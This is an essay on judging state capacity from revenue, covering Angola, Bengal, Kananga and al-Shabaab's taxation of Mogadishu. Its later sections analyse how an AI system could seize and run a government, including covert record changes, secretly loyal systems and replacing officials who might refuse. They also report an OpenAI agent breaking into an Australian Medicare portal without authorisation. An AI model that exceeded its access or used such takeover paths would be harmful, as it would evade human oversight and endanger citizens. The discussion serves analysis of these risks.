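Kurtz and Schrank expect a state's performance in one region or task to be only weakly related to its performance in others, and any national score hides such differences. Suppose that in each of two countries, officials reach half of all households. In the first country they reach half the households in every province, while in the second they reach everyone on the coast and no one in the mountains. The first government has a problem with its staff, whereas the second may face a rebellion. Soifer therefore wants a measure that includes both the state's average reach and how much its reach varies from place to place.

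A state's reach can be even without being strong. Soifer describes the Chilean state as effective in essentially all of its territory and the Haitian state as absent almost everywhere, so both are even. Peru's reach is uneven. Soifer's *State Infrastructural Power* cites the political scientist Deborah Yashar's argument that the Peruvian state has never exercised effective control over the Amazon.

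## When does revenue mislead about control?

Revenue can overstate or understate a government's reach. Judging by revenue alone, an oil state in the middle of a civil war can look well governed because it collects a great deal of money, even if it can't find most of its people. A thrifty state with excellent records could find nearly anyone, but it can look weak because it collects little.

### Oil wells and a seaport

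A resource rent is state income from a concentrated source such as oil, which a government can collect with little contact with the population. In Angola in the 1990s, this income depended very little on how much of the country the government controlled. After rejecting the result of the 1992 election, the rebel movement UNITA went back to war and within about a year held roughly two thirds of the country. But most of the oil lay offshore, largely beyond the rebels' reach. Foreign companies pumped it and paid the government, which drew most of its revenue from oil. Output rose from just under half a million barrels a day in 1990 to about three quarters of a million in 2000, although the government was fighting UNITA for much of the decade.

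Angola's government had to hold the capital and parts of the coast to receive oil revenue, but it did not need to know who farmed the central highlands. The oil did help pay for the army that defeated UNITA in 2002, so such revenue can help a government win control of a country it does not yet govern.

A state with large oil revenue can still have extensive reach over its population. Norway collects a great deal from petroleum, but its tax office also knows what individuals earn. A researcher can subtract the oil money and look at what is left, which in Norway includes a large income tax.

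A seaport can have a similar effect, because officials at one gate can collect charges on goods bound for millions of people. *Commerce Under Siege* (2025), from the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, puts the Somali federal government's domestic revenue for 2023 at $329.5 million, a quarter more than the year before. The vast majority came from business activity in the capital, Mogadishu, whose port handles 7,000 to 10,000 containers a month. Yet by August 2023 the government's offensive against the Islamist group al-Shabaab had begun to stall, and that month the group killed as many as 178 soldiers at a base the army had just captured. The growth in revenue was very weak evidence of whether the government could hold a village 300 miles from the port.

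### Buying the right to collect

In tax farming, a private person pays the ruler a fixed sum for the right to collect a tax and keeps whatever he raises above it. Suppose a ruler of 1,000 villages sells the right to tax 100 of them for 3,500 coins a year. The buyer collects 5,000, spends 400 on his collectors and keeps 1,100. The ruler's income is regular, and he needs no list of households because the buyer has one. If the ruler later wants to collect the tax himself, he will have to get that list or send clerks to make another.

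The auction gives him some information, since bidders who know the villages should push the price towards what the tax can yield. But they may agree beforehand to bid low.

Tax farming could also be cheaper. Balán, Bergeron and colleagues (2021), in *Local Elites as State Capacity*, cite the sociologist Edgar Kiser's estimate that collecting customs in seventeenth-century England cost about 20 per cent of the revenue through state officials, but only 8 per cent through contracts with local elites. On £100,000 of customs, that would leave £92,000 instead of £80,000, before the contractor took his profit. A treasury could therefore gain money by giving up direct contact with taxpayers.

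According to the same account, rulers seldom farmed out taxes on land or persons. Those taxes had a predictable yield, so a ruler could notice when some of it went missing. Trade was harder to predict, and until the early eighteenth century farming was the normal way to collect customs and excise (a tax on goods sold within the country). Regular income from a customs farm is therefore weak evidence of the state's reach even at the ports, and it is no evidence of its reach in the villages.

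### Bengal under the East India Company

In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the East India Company, an English trading company with its own army, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The Company had few men who understood the revenue system, and at first it left the work to Indian deputies. A famine followed in 1769–70. Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal in 1772, told the directors in London that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, though some historians think that figure is too high. He also reported what the Company had collected.

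| Year | Net revenue of Bengal, in millions of rupees |
|---|---|
| 1768–69 | 15.3 |
| 1769–70 | 13.1 |
| 1770–71 | 14.0 |
| 1771–72 | 15.7 |

If Hastings was right about the deaths, the survivors were paying about 55 per cent more per head in 1771–72 than before the famine. He admitted that revenue had been "violently kept up to its former standard". The Company's collectors did this partly by charging those who remained for neighbours who had died or fled, as the Ottomans did in Bozok. The figures show that the collectors could apply great pressure. But someone in London who saw only the totals for the first and last years would have had no reason to suspect a famine.

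Hastings then auctioned the right to collect for five years, and many bidders promised more than the land could yield. In 1793 the governor-general, Lord Cornwallis, permanently fixed what each landlord, or zamindar, owed. The total for the three provinces was about 26.8 million rupees a year, and the landlords were supposed to keep roughly a tenth of the rents. If a landlord had not paid by sunset on the due date, the Company could auction his land. Historians estimate that between a third and a half of Bengal's estates changed hands in the next two decades.

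This was real control over the landlords. The Company knew who they were, noticed when they paid late, and could take away what they valued most. It knew far less about the people who farmed the land, because the landlord decided what each tenant paid and his agents kept the accounts. Officials began a systematic field-by-field record of tenants' holdings only after the Bengal Tenancy Act of 1885, 120 years after the emperor's grant. A landlord could double his rents without changing the Company's income, so the payment worked like tribute even though everyone called it land revenue.

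### Full records and low taxes

Singapore's low tax revenue makes its state look weaker than it is. Taxes come to roughly 13 per cent of GDP, compared with an average of about 34 per cent in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Yet citizens must register for an identity card at 15, and young men do about two years of national service. Employers must also pay into a savings account in each worker's name. For most workers up to the age of 55, employer and worker contributions together come to 37 per cent of wages, up to a monthly ceiling. This money belongs to the worker and does not count as tax, so the tax ratio leaves out some of the best evidence that the government can find people and see what they earn.

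Revenue can also understate a ruler's control when he takes service instead of money. In 1733 Frederick William I of Prussia gave each infantry regiment a recruiting district of about 5,000 hearths and each cavalry regiment one of about 1,800. The regiments kept lists of the boys who lived there. To call one up, an officer had to find a particular person in a particular village, much as a tax collector does, but the treasury's books recorded the recruit only as an expense. Prussia also raised plenty of tax, but a state that relied more heavily on service, as the Ottomans did in the towns they exempted from tax for their loyalty, would look weaker in its accounts than it was.

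However, low receipts are not a sign of hidden strength, because a government that chose not to charge people may report the same income as one that tried and failed. In the Congolese city of Kananga, the government did try, and researchers recorded who paid.

### Chiefs and state agents in Kananga

In 2018 the provincial government of Kasaï-Central ran a door-to-door campaign to collect property tax in Kananga, the provincial capital, which has over a million inhabitants. In the preceding years, the government's tax revenue had been about $0.30 per person a year. Balán and colleagues worked with the government to randomly assign tax ministry agents to collect in some neighbourhoods and city chiefs in others. The chiefs are respected residents whom local elders nominate. They settle disputes and organise unpaid work on roads and bridges.

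The rest of the procedure was the same. Working in pairs, the collectors went from house to house, recorded the owners and gave each property a tax number. Owners of houses made of mud brick or similar materials owed about $2 a year, and owners of cement houses about $9. The collectors then had the rest of the month to return to people who had not paid. They printed receipts on handheld machines. On average, they earned 30 per cent of what they deposited, plus a small fee for each house they registered.

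Where state agents collected, 6.3 per cent of owners paid, compared with 9.5 per cent where chiefs collected. Chiefs raised 44 per cent more revenue from about 50 per cent more payers. Revenue rose slightly less than the number of payers because the additional payers all lived in houses taxed at $2.

The chiefs' advantage came after registration, when they could choose which households to visit again. They did not visit people more often than the agents did. Nor were they more persuasive, since they collected no more than the agents during registration, when every collector had to follow a fixed route from house to house. In a third group of neighbourhoods, state agents met the local chief for half a day before their return visits. They went through the register line by line, and the chief rated each household's ability and willingness to pay on a three-point scale. Compliance there was 2.2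 percentage points higher than where agents worked without advice, so the meeting gave agents about two thirds of the chiefs' advantage.

Chiefs were about 2 percentage points more likely than agents to take bribes. But they assessed houses more accurately and more often gave elderly and disabled people the exemptions the law required, and the researchers found no sign that people trusted the government less as a result. The researchers calculated that a government would have to consider a dollar paid in bribes 15 times as important as a dollar of net revenue before it preferred its own agents. However, the calculation covers only one campaign, and a chief who gets used to taking bribes may be hard to stop later.

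Whether the chiefs' knowledge counts as state strength depends on what strength means. *State capacity and inclusive development* (vom Hau, 2012) treats ties with people outside the government as one part of state capacity, alongside competent organisation and territorial reach. On this view, a tax ministry that can call on 111 chiefs is stronger than one that can't. Vom Hau also discusses research on governments that tolerated corruption among their officials and still directed them effectively, because the leaders tracked who was taking what. He warns that these cases may be exceptional.

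Kananga's government could monitor part of the chiefs' work because the machines stored every receipt and officials compared the totals with the deposits. It had less control over the chiefs themselves, who often serve for life, draw no regular salary and answer mainly to their neighbours. The government very rarely removes one. The chiefs also trusted the provincial government less than its own agents did. This looks more like dependence on the chiefs than state strength, though the half-day meetings show that the government could at least record some of what they knew. It could test whether it had retained that knowledge by sending the agents back a year later without the chiefs. If compliance fell to 6.3 per cent again, that would suggest it had not.

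Under either kind of collector, more than 90 per cent of owners paid nothing. The campaign had produced a new register of 45,162 properties, which left out the commune of Nganza because the government thought collection impossible there after the violence of 2017. A ruler can therefore have a good register of owners who don't pay, so a register can mislead about control as easily as revenue can.

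### Two tax collectors in Mogadishu

Al-Shabaab gave up direct control of Mogadishu more than a decade ago, but it still collects money there every year. GI-TOC interviewed more than 70 businesspeople, residents and security officials in early 2024 to find out how. The group demands 2.5 per cent of a business's accumulated wealth each year as *zakat*, an Islamic alms tax, and charges separately for imports and property sales. Port employees reportedly pass it the cargo manifests. Five notaries supply details of sales, and a junior municipal employee reports land deals in return for 5 per cent of the money. A company's agent can dispute the group's valuation with documents that support a lower one.

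The zakat is a tax in the sense used here, because it is a recurring charge that the group's finance officials assess by rule. This is so even though the group is a banned armed organisation that may kill a business owner who refuses to pay. The money that a committee of trucking companies pays jointly for incoming containers is closer to tribute.

Mann pointed out that a state's rivals can copy its techniques. In Mogadishu, al-Shabaab uses the state's own records. The port, the notaries and the municipality record trade and property for the government, and informants pass that information to al-Shabaab.

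Estimates of al-Shabaab's revenue vary widely. *Al-Shabaab revenue hits $200m annually, report finds* (Mataan, 2025) summarises research by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Jethro Norman of the Danish Institute for International Studies gave figures in allAfrica's *Al-Shabab Remains Stronger Than Ever After Two Decades of Peacekeeping in Somalia*, and WardheerNews' *UN Report Warns Al-Shabaab Is Adapting Rather Than Retreating* (2026) reports the latest UN figures.

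| Estimate | Date | All of Somalia, per year | Mogadishu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study cited by GI-TOC | 2019–20 | $163.8 million | About $56 million a year |
| Combating Terrorism Center | 2025 | $100–200 million | – |
| Norman | 2026 | $100–150 million | – |
| UN Monitoring Team | To June 2026 | – | Down from $12–15 million to about $5–9 million a month |

These figures conflict. At $12–15 million a month, Mogadishu alone would have brought in $144–180 million a year, about as much as the other estimates give for the entire country. Even the reduced UN figure comes to $60–108 million a year, more than the $56 million of 2019–20. Either the earlier study missed a great deal of money or the UN figures are too high. The UN Security Council's *Final report of the Panel of Experts pursuant to resolution 2713 (2023)* (2025) gives no total that would settle the matter. The experts could not visit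 Somalia, and their finance specialist started work only a month before they submitted the report. They did find that al-Shabaab was still extorting money outside the areas where it has a heavy presence, above all in Mogadishu.

The group's income also depended little on some of the territory it lost. The government's 2022–23 offensive retook land mainly in Hirshabelle and Galmudug, which had supplied only 21.3 per cent of the group's revenue, according to the study GI-TOC cites.

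Changes in who paid are the best evidence of whom people in Mogadishu obey. During the offensive, the government threatened to revoke the permits of traders who paid al-Shabaab, and it announced in January 2023 that it had frozen 250 bank accounts. Many business owners stopped paying. Some switched off their phones to avoid the group's calls, or moved temporarily to Istanbul, Nairobi or Dubai. When the offensive stalled, most began paying again. The owners of the SYL Hotel, which stood inside a ring of government checkpoints, apparently felt safe enough to refuse a demand for $12,500. Gunmen attacked the hotel in March 2024.

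The two authorities also gave conflicting orders. In late 2023 the government told businesses to install security cameras, a demand for information rather than money. Many complied, and al-Shabaab started bombing them. In February 2024, bombs aimed at six electronics sellers in the capital's main market killed at least eight people. Shopkeepers could not obey both sides, so their choice showed which one they feared more at the time.

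By August 2026, UN monitors were reporting that the group's income in Mogadishu had fallen. The Somali National News Agency says that cameras and undercover officers in the markets have broken up the group's collection networks. That may be right, but the agency is state-owned. The income may also have fallen because several senior members who dealt with explosives and finance reportedly died between December 2025 and February 2026.

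Routine collection therefore shows who can make people obey, even in a city that another authority formally governs, but it doesn't show whether people accept the collector as legitimate. allAfrica's *What Al-Shabaab Understands About Somali Authority* (2026) makes the best case that al-Shabaab has some legitimacy. A trader at one of its checkpoints pays a fixed rate and gets a receipt that lets him through the next one, whereas government soldiers each take a separate bribe. *Checkpoints and road security*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), describes the same difference. The allAfrica analysis concludes that people accept an authority whose rules are regular. It considers the objection that predictability under threat of death is not legitimacy, and calls it partly right and partly beside the point.

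The evidence from Mogadishu supports the objection. Owners stopped paying when they thought the government might protect them, which suggests they had not accepted the charge. In central Somalia, clans rose against al-Shabaab in 2022 partly because it would not reduce its demands during a drought. International Crisis Group's *New Chapter, Same Stalemate* reports that al-Shabaab has since tried to improve relations with the people it rules and to rely less on force, so some may now pay more willingly.

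Saying that al-Shabaab governs the capital would also overstate its control. It can tax a large importer and punish him, but it cannot hold the port or run the ministries, and it exempts street hawkers. Two authorities can collect regular revenue from the same container, so regular revenue cannot show that either has sole control.

### Three further checks

People who still want to measure control by revenue can combine revenue figures with a register, a map of where the government collects, and a record of what happens when it changes the rate. The next table applies all four tests to the cases above.

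| Case | Regular revenue | Who is on the register | Where it collects | When rates change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angola in the 1990s | High, from oil | Few people in rebel areas | Mainly offshore oilfields | Oil income does not depend on people's tax rates |
| Bengal after 1793 | High and fixed | Landlords, but few tenants | Nearly every estate | Not tested, since the dues were fixed for ever |
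| Singapore | Low for a rich country | Everyone | The whole country | Payroll deductions follow the new rate |
| Kananga in 2018 | Very low | Owners of 45,162 properties | The city except Nganza | More owners pay when the rate is lower |
| Al-Shabaab in Mogadishu | Substantial | Larger businesses and property owners | Port, markets and property deals | Unknown |

The last column is the hardest to fill but can be the most informative. During the Kananga campaign, the government also offered randomly chosen households a lower tax rate. In *The State Capacity Ceiling on Tax Rates*, Bergeron, Tourek and Weigel (2024) found that weak enforcement limited how much the government could usefully charge, and that a rate about a third lower would have raised the most money. The experiment shows that collectors could bring different bills to different households and that owners responded to them, but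 also that the government had little power to make owners pay more.

The combined test corrects the worst mistakes, but not all of them. With it, a researcher would not mistake Angola's oil money or Bengal's fixed dues for evidence of control, and would count Singapore's registration of its people as evidence of control. But al-Shabaab would still do fairly well on the first two checks in a city it does not hold, so a researcher also has to ask whether anyone else is collecting from the same people. A government can also seem to know more than it does when its information comes from someone else. In Kananga, an agent's register held notes from a meeting with the chief, but the following year only the chief could say which of them were out of date. The test also cannot measure control in exempt towns such as Konya and Kayseri, because nobody was trying to collect there.

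Foreign support is even harder to allow for. International partners spend an estimated $1.5 billion a year on peacekeeping, counter-insurgency and the Somali security forces, according to GI-TOC, more than four times the federal government's revenue in 2023. The government might pass every check in Mogadishu only because of other countries' money and soldiers. In July 2026 the United States announced that by 31 December it would stop funding the UN office that supports the African Union's troops in Somalia, allAfrica reports. If the government is still collecting revenue at the port a year after that date, that will be better evidence of its own control than its 2023 accounts.

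## What would an AI have to do to govern through institutions it had seized?

In Mogadishu, the government and al-Shabaab both depend on port workers, notaries and clerks to find out who owes them money. An AI system that seized a modern state would find much of this work already running on computers, and control of the computers might look like control of the country. But a government also has to give orders that other people accept, get them carried out, and keep going when something goes wrong. Four conditions are involved:

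- access: the system can read and change the records and software the government uses
- valid orders: it can issue instructions in a form that officials, banks and courts treat as binding
- compliance: officials and the public do what the instructions require
- persistence: all this continues when people resist or systems fail

An AI system would govern a country if it met all four conditions routinely across the territory. One successful order or control of a single ministry would not be enough. The system would not need a title, since it could rule through a president who signed whatever it drafted.

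### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an agent run by the American company OpenAI gained unauthorised access to a small part of the Australian government's computers. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, between about four and five in the morning on 19 June (18 June in the United States).

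OpenAI later told the government that the agent had got in, without an account or password, by making the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It then read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept a way back in.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal held aggregate statistics for researchers and that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. He said the main Medicare system had not been compromised, so nothing suggests the agent could have changed what Medicare pays a doctor. The agent met the first condition on one old server but did not give anyone orders.

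The breach went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August but did not email the government until 10 September. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later in an inbox for tip-offs from the public. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

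Access can stay secret for months, but an order has to reach the people who carry it out. An intruder might get around this by changing records that officials already follow. If it altered the bank details of 200 suppliers in a ministry's payment system, clerks would pay the wrong accounts on the usual day, believing they were doing their jobs, until the suppliers complained. This kind of secret control works best where nobody has a reason to check, which rules out most of what people notice a government doing.

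### A minister without legal powers

Albania has given an AI system a title but very little authority. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, a virtual assistant, would be minister for public procurement. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Diella's main task was to assess every bid for a public contract independently so that tenders would be free of corruption.

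Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down parts of two presidential decrees on the appointment. The court refused on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. According to an Albanian news report, *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the majority held that the decrees had legal effect only for the prime minister and created no new powers or institutions, so the court could not review them in the abstract. The judges described Diella as a tool for processing data in public tenders, with no legal capacity of its own, and not as a minister in the legal sense. Two judges dissented and would have annulled the provisions.

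Diella's appointment remains in force, according to Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella”* (2026). But if Diella has no legal capacity to act, a valid contract award presumably still needs an official's authority. The ministerial title does not meet even the second condition.

Diella seems to be more useful as a help desk. Tv Klan's *Kryeministri Rama* reports that by November 2026 it could handle 19 services on e-Albania, the state's online portal, in response to a spoken request. According to a video message transcribed in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, it has about 20,000 interactions a day. The same message, from more than a year after the appointment, still describes the transformation of procurement as future work.

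An AI system that advises the officials who sign contracts could have real influence if they always took its advice. A researcher could test this by comparing its recommendations with the contracts awarded, especially where an official had a reason to prefer another bidder.

### What a usurper would inherit

William's collectors in England worked from lists that English kings had left behind, and a modern tax office would give a usurper far more. Employers deduct tax from wages and send it to the government before the worker is paid. Employers and banks also report what they pay each person. In many jurisdictions, most taxpayers now log in to a return that the tax office has already filled in with this data, according to the OECD's *Tax administration then and now* (2025).

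Some of this information arrives without anyone sending it by hand. RegFollower, a tax news service, reports that about 80 per cent of tax administrations in one survey received data directly from businesses' systems, in addition to payroll data. Some of these transfers were machine to machine. Most administrations could already complete the whole return for many income tax payers.

A tax office relies heavily on employers' reports to know what people earn. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that people fail to report about 1 per cent of income that is subject to withholding and full reporting by others, compared with 55 per cent of income that nobody else has to report in any detail. An AI running that office would know a nurse's salary almost exactly but might miss more than half of what a gardener earned in cash.

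Tax offices also use AI. VATupdate's *OECD report Tax Administration 2025* (2025), a summary of an OECD comparison of 58 jurisdictions, reports that 69 per cent of administrations were using it by 2023. Tax administrations collected 63 per cent of government revenue, and as many as 99 per cent of returns for value added tax, a tax on sales, arrived electronically. VATupdate also summarises an inventory of 54 administrations in which more than 70 per cent used AI, particularly to detect fraud and manage compliance.

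Danes (2025), in *OECD report finds limited AI use in tax administrations amid regulatory barriers*, describes another OECD study, which examined more than 200 uses of AI in government. That study, however, found that adoption in tax administration remained limited because of restrictions on using tax data and problems managing it. Both findings can be true, because an office that uses one program to pick out suspicious returns counts as an AI user even if officials do nearly everything else.

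### From a name to a debt

An AI system that took over a tax office would have to complete the same chain of steps to collect taxes as the ruler of 1,000 villages. Whether it would need taxes at all is a separate question. The division of labour in the table is typical of countries with highly digital tax offices, though the details vary.

| Step | What software can do | What still needs people |
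|---|---|---|
| Identify the payer | Match tax numbers with reports from employers and banks | Find those who work for cash or are on no register |
| Record income | Receive payroll, invoice and bank data | Enter honest figures and inspect businesses |
| Assess | Calculate the tax and fill in the return | Value unusual property and hear appeals |
| Demand | Send the bill and reminders | Reach people who are offline or have moved |
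| Collect | Process deductions from wages and bank accounts | Run the businesses and banks that pass on the money |
| Enforce | Add penalties and identify what the debtor owns | Rule on disputes, enter premises, seize goods and make arrests |

Some of these steps involve people because the law requires it. German law has allowed fully automatic tax assessments since 2017, unless something in the case gives an official a reason to look at it. Britain's tax office can take some debts straight from a bank account, but it promises to visit the debtor in person first. A usurper could skip the visit and still be technically able to take the money. Today's use of AI therefore understates how much a lawless government could automate. But the usurper would risk failing the second condition, because a bank might refuse a deduction that had no legal basis.

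Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used software to calculate welfare debts by averaging people's yearly incomes over fortnights, often without an official checking the result. The Federal Court heard in 2021 that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had recovered A$751 million, or about 43 per cent, from about 381,000 of them. Not all of them had chosen to pay, since some of the money was deducted from benefits and tax refunds. The government ended this method after legal challenges and repaid what it had taken. The software had identified people and collected money from them, but it could not keep the scheme going once the government accepted that it was illegal.

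The number of people a tax office needs depends on how many taxpayers resist at once. Suppose that in another invented country 300,000 employers withhold tax from nine million workers, and a million people work for themselves. In a normal year, reminders and bank deductions settle all but 30,000 debts, and a hundred enforcement officers handle these, 300 each. If a fifth of the employers then stopped sending in the tax, the 60,000 new cases would occupy every officer for two years. The software would identify each of these employers on the first missed payday, but it could collect from them quickly only if it controlled their bank accounts or could find many more officers.

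### Kapp takes the ministries

In Germany in 1920, rebels seized the government's buildings but could do little without its staff. The government had ordered a naval brigade to disband, but General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around Berlin, refused to disband it. On 13 March the brigade, about 5,000 strong, marched into the city and occupied the government quarter. Most army commanders were unwilling to fire on it. President Friedrich Ebert and most of his ministers fled to Dresden and then Stuttgart, and Wolfgang Kapp, an official from East Prussia, declared himself chancellor.

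Kapp now had the ministries and any files in them, but senior civil servants in Berlin refused to work for him. When he demanded money from the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, its officials refused because he had no authority to sign for it. According to a well-known story, he then asked the brigade's commander, Hermann Ehrhardt, to take the cash by force, and Ehrhardt replied that he was an officer, not a bank robber.

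Social Democrats and trade unions meanwhile called a general strike, which about 12 million workers joined. The trains stopped, and much of Berlin lost gas, water and electricity. Kapp gave up on 17 March, just over four days after the brigade arrived.

It is hard to say which refusal did most to bring Kapp down. The strike put pressure on everyone in Berlin, and he was also losing the support of some troops and police. The elected government was still issuing orders from Stuttgart, so an official who defied Kapp could say that he was obeying the law. The provincial governor and the army commander in East Prussia did recognise Kapp. Officials would face a similar choice if an AI system seized a capital while the old government survived elsewhere. If the AI had captured or imitated the old government, they might not know whose orders they were following.

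Some of Kapp's problems would be easier to solve with software. A payment program checks whether an order carries the right credentials but usually cannot tell who is using them. In February 2016, hackers used the credentials of Bangladesh's central bank to send the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 payment orders worth nearly $1 billion. Five orders, worth $101 million, went through. The New York bank stopped the others, partly because the word "Jupiter" in a branch's address happened to match a name on a sanctions list. The stolen credentials worked much better than Kapp's signature had, but they didn't make the hackers a government. The theft also became harder once people started asking questions.

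### What if nobody has to obey?

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove the check that Kapp faced. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force and civil servants to carry out his policies. If AI systems could do those jobs and were loyal to him alone, he would no longer need people who might refuse. Developers might make such systems openly loyal to one leader or give them secret loyalties, and a small group might keep the most capable systems to itself.

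They are concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy. Although they are writing about people who use AI to take power, their argument about refusal also applies if an AI system itself seizes power, provided it can control the systems doing the officials' work.

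Automation could lawfully weaken officials' power to resist a coup before anyone attempts one. Suppose a ministry has 10,000 officials and, over ten years, replaces 9,000 of them with AI systems to save money. A usurper who gains control of those systems then has to win over or replace only the other 1,000. Kapp had no such advantage, because he needed the existing civil servants on his first morning. However, the remaining 1,000 might include the engineers who could disconnect the systems, and a refusal by 20 of them could do more damage than a strike by 2,000 clerks.

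Mann argues that outside groups could not do the state's job without reorganising themselves, which gives us reason to doubt that replacing officials would be enough. In his example, General Motors rules the assembly of cars and some of the life chances of its workers and shareholders, but it does not rule the territory around Detroit. Companies expand wherever they see an opportunity, and churches spread through networks of believers, often across borders. A state has to deal with everyone inside a boundary, including people who bring it no benefit.

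A large group of AI agents that write software and run businesses could resemble General Motors more than a state. To govern, the group would have to settle a dispute between two families over a well in a mountain village by the same rules it used in the capital. Someone or something would have to inspect the well, hear both families and make the loser accept the decision. The group would therefore need a chain of command, local offices and a way to check whether the offices' reports were honest.

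An AI system might make part of this change much more easily than a company or a church could. Its operators, or the system itself, could copy the same software to 1,000 district offices and have each copy apply the same rules. But each district would still need people or machines to do physical work. Human plotters who handed the administration to AI might lose control of it, much as Mann thought powerful groups lose control of the states they support. An AI system could also lose control of its own copies if they received different instructions or learned different things.

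Threatening people instead of replacing them would also have limits. Mann observed in 1984 that the superpowers could impose friendly governments abroad but could not make those governments conform closely to their wishes. An AI system that ruled officials by fear might similarly get taxes and public obedience without knowing whether anyone had followed its detailed instructions. Mann thought that force alone would not hold a society together in the long run, and that people also need enforceable rules that they normally take for granted.

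The two arguments conflict less than they first appear to. An AI system that had replaced the officials and set up local agents it could supervise would already have made the organisational change Mann thought necessary. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are right that people who are no longer needed cannot stop a usurper just by refusing to work. But Mann's argument makes it doubtful that controlling the central ministries would let a usurper stop needing those people, because much of a government's work happens elsewhere.

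### Old channels, new orders

A usurper might not need to build new tools of repression. In *Mann, war, and cyberspace*, the political scientist Sidney Tarrow considers the misuse of existing channels a greater danger to American democracy in wartime than a change to a despotic state.

Officials took the 1940 United States census for ordinary purposes, but in 1942 the Census Bureau gave the army detailed counts of where Japanese Americans lived. The counts helped the army plan their removal from the West Coast, and the government eventually confined about 120,000 people. An AI system with access to payrolls and bank records could use them in a similar way but in much more detail, for example to stop the salaries of all the judges who had ruled against it. It would need very few new officials, since employers and banks would make the changes through systems they already used.

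Firms can also use these channels to resist, as Tarrow recognises. An employer who withholds tax for the government can stop passing it on, and a bank can go to court before freezing an account. How much this protects people depends on whether staff or software handle the instructions. A payroll company's staff can question an unusual instruction if they have to approve it, but if the company's software accepts anything with the right credentials, they may learn of the instruction only after it has taken effect.

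### When the systems fail

Officials who can refuse an order can also keep a government running after its computers stop. In April 2022 the criminal group Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and forced it to shut down its tax and customs systems. Customs officers and importers switched to paper forms and email. The new president declared a national emergency in May, and the main online tax system was down for about two months.

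Trade slowed badly, but goods still crossed the border because people at the ports knew the procedures. An AI government that had dismissed such people would be less vulnerable to strikes but more vulnerable to failures of its own systems. It could keep spare data centres and power supplies in several regions, and rehearse what each would do if it lost contact with the others. But as long as it relied on people to repair cables and deliver spare parts, they could still refuse.

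## Would an AI ruler need revenue from people?

An AI government that relied on people to repair its cables would need their work, but it might not need their taxes. Rulers in earlier centuries wanted money largely to pay soldiers and officials. A program that does a clerk's job needs no salary, though someone has to supply its electricity and hardware. If AI systems also produced most of what the country sold, the government could fund itself from their output and stop taxing people. Tax receipts from households would then fall to zero even if the government could still find every household.

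### Two arguments from 2025

Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how people could gradually lose their influence over the state without a coup. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, sets out the steps. AI systems become more capable than human experts in many connected fields. Companies use them to replace workers, and later the people who make economic decisions. AI-generated material changes the culture and may exploit human weaknesses. Governments also come to rely on AI, and become effective but lose democratic participation. At this last step, a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. It may also use AI to influence what people think and do, making it harder for them to organise against it.

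*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that a government gains revenue by looking after people. A government that pays for a school gets some of the money back, because educated workers earn more and pay more tax. Once AI can do their jobs more cheaply, the school no longer brings in revenue. The government's income comes from AI companies instead, and people who neither earn wages nor pay tax have little to bargain with. The paper compares such a government with states that live on resource rents, and suggests watching where governments' money comes from. In 2022 company taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average OECD state's revenue. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's.

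Suppose an invented government starts near the OECD average, and AI then makes company profits soar while wages collapse.

| Source, in billions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Company taxes | 11.5 | 115 |
| Other taxes, mostly on people's earnings and spending | 88.5 | 44 |
| Total | 100 | 159 |
| Companies' share | 11.5% | 72% |

It could be wrong to conclude from the total alone that the state had grown much stronger, or from the second row alone that it had lost half its reach, because neither figure shows whether the tax office still knows where people live.

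Drago and Laine expect states to gain far more infrastructural power, in Mann's sense, as AI advances, because AI would help a government spot nearly every major threat to its rule. If they are right, household tax receipts would fall while the state's reach grew, so anyone using those receipts to measure control would wrongly conclude that it had weakened.

### Are oil states a good guide?

Some oil states have treated their people much better than others. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI output, also draws the comparison with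 oil states, but it claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record.

Eibl and Hertog think rulers in countries like Oman spent money on their people because they faced a credible threat of revolt. A ruler can therefore need his subjects to stay quiet even when he no longer needs their money. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people for long in a world of advanced AI, because the government could withdraw its concessions later and cheap autonomous drones might make an uprising hopeless.

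Like Norway's, Chile's far-reaching state has relied heavily on a resource. Nitrate and iodine supplied about half of its revenue by 1900.

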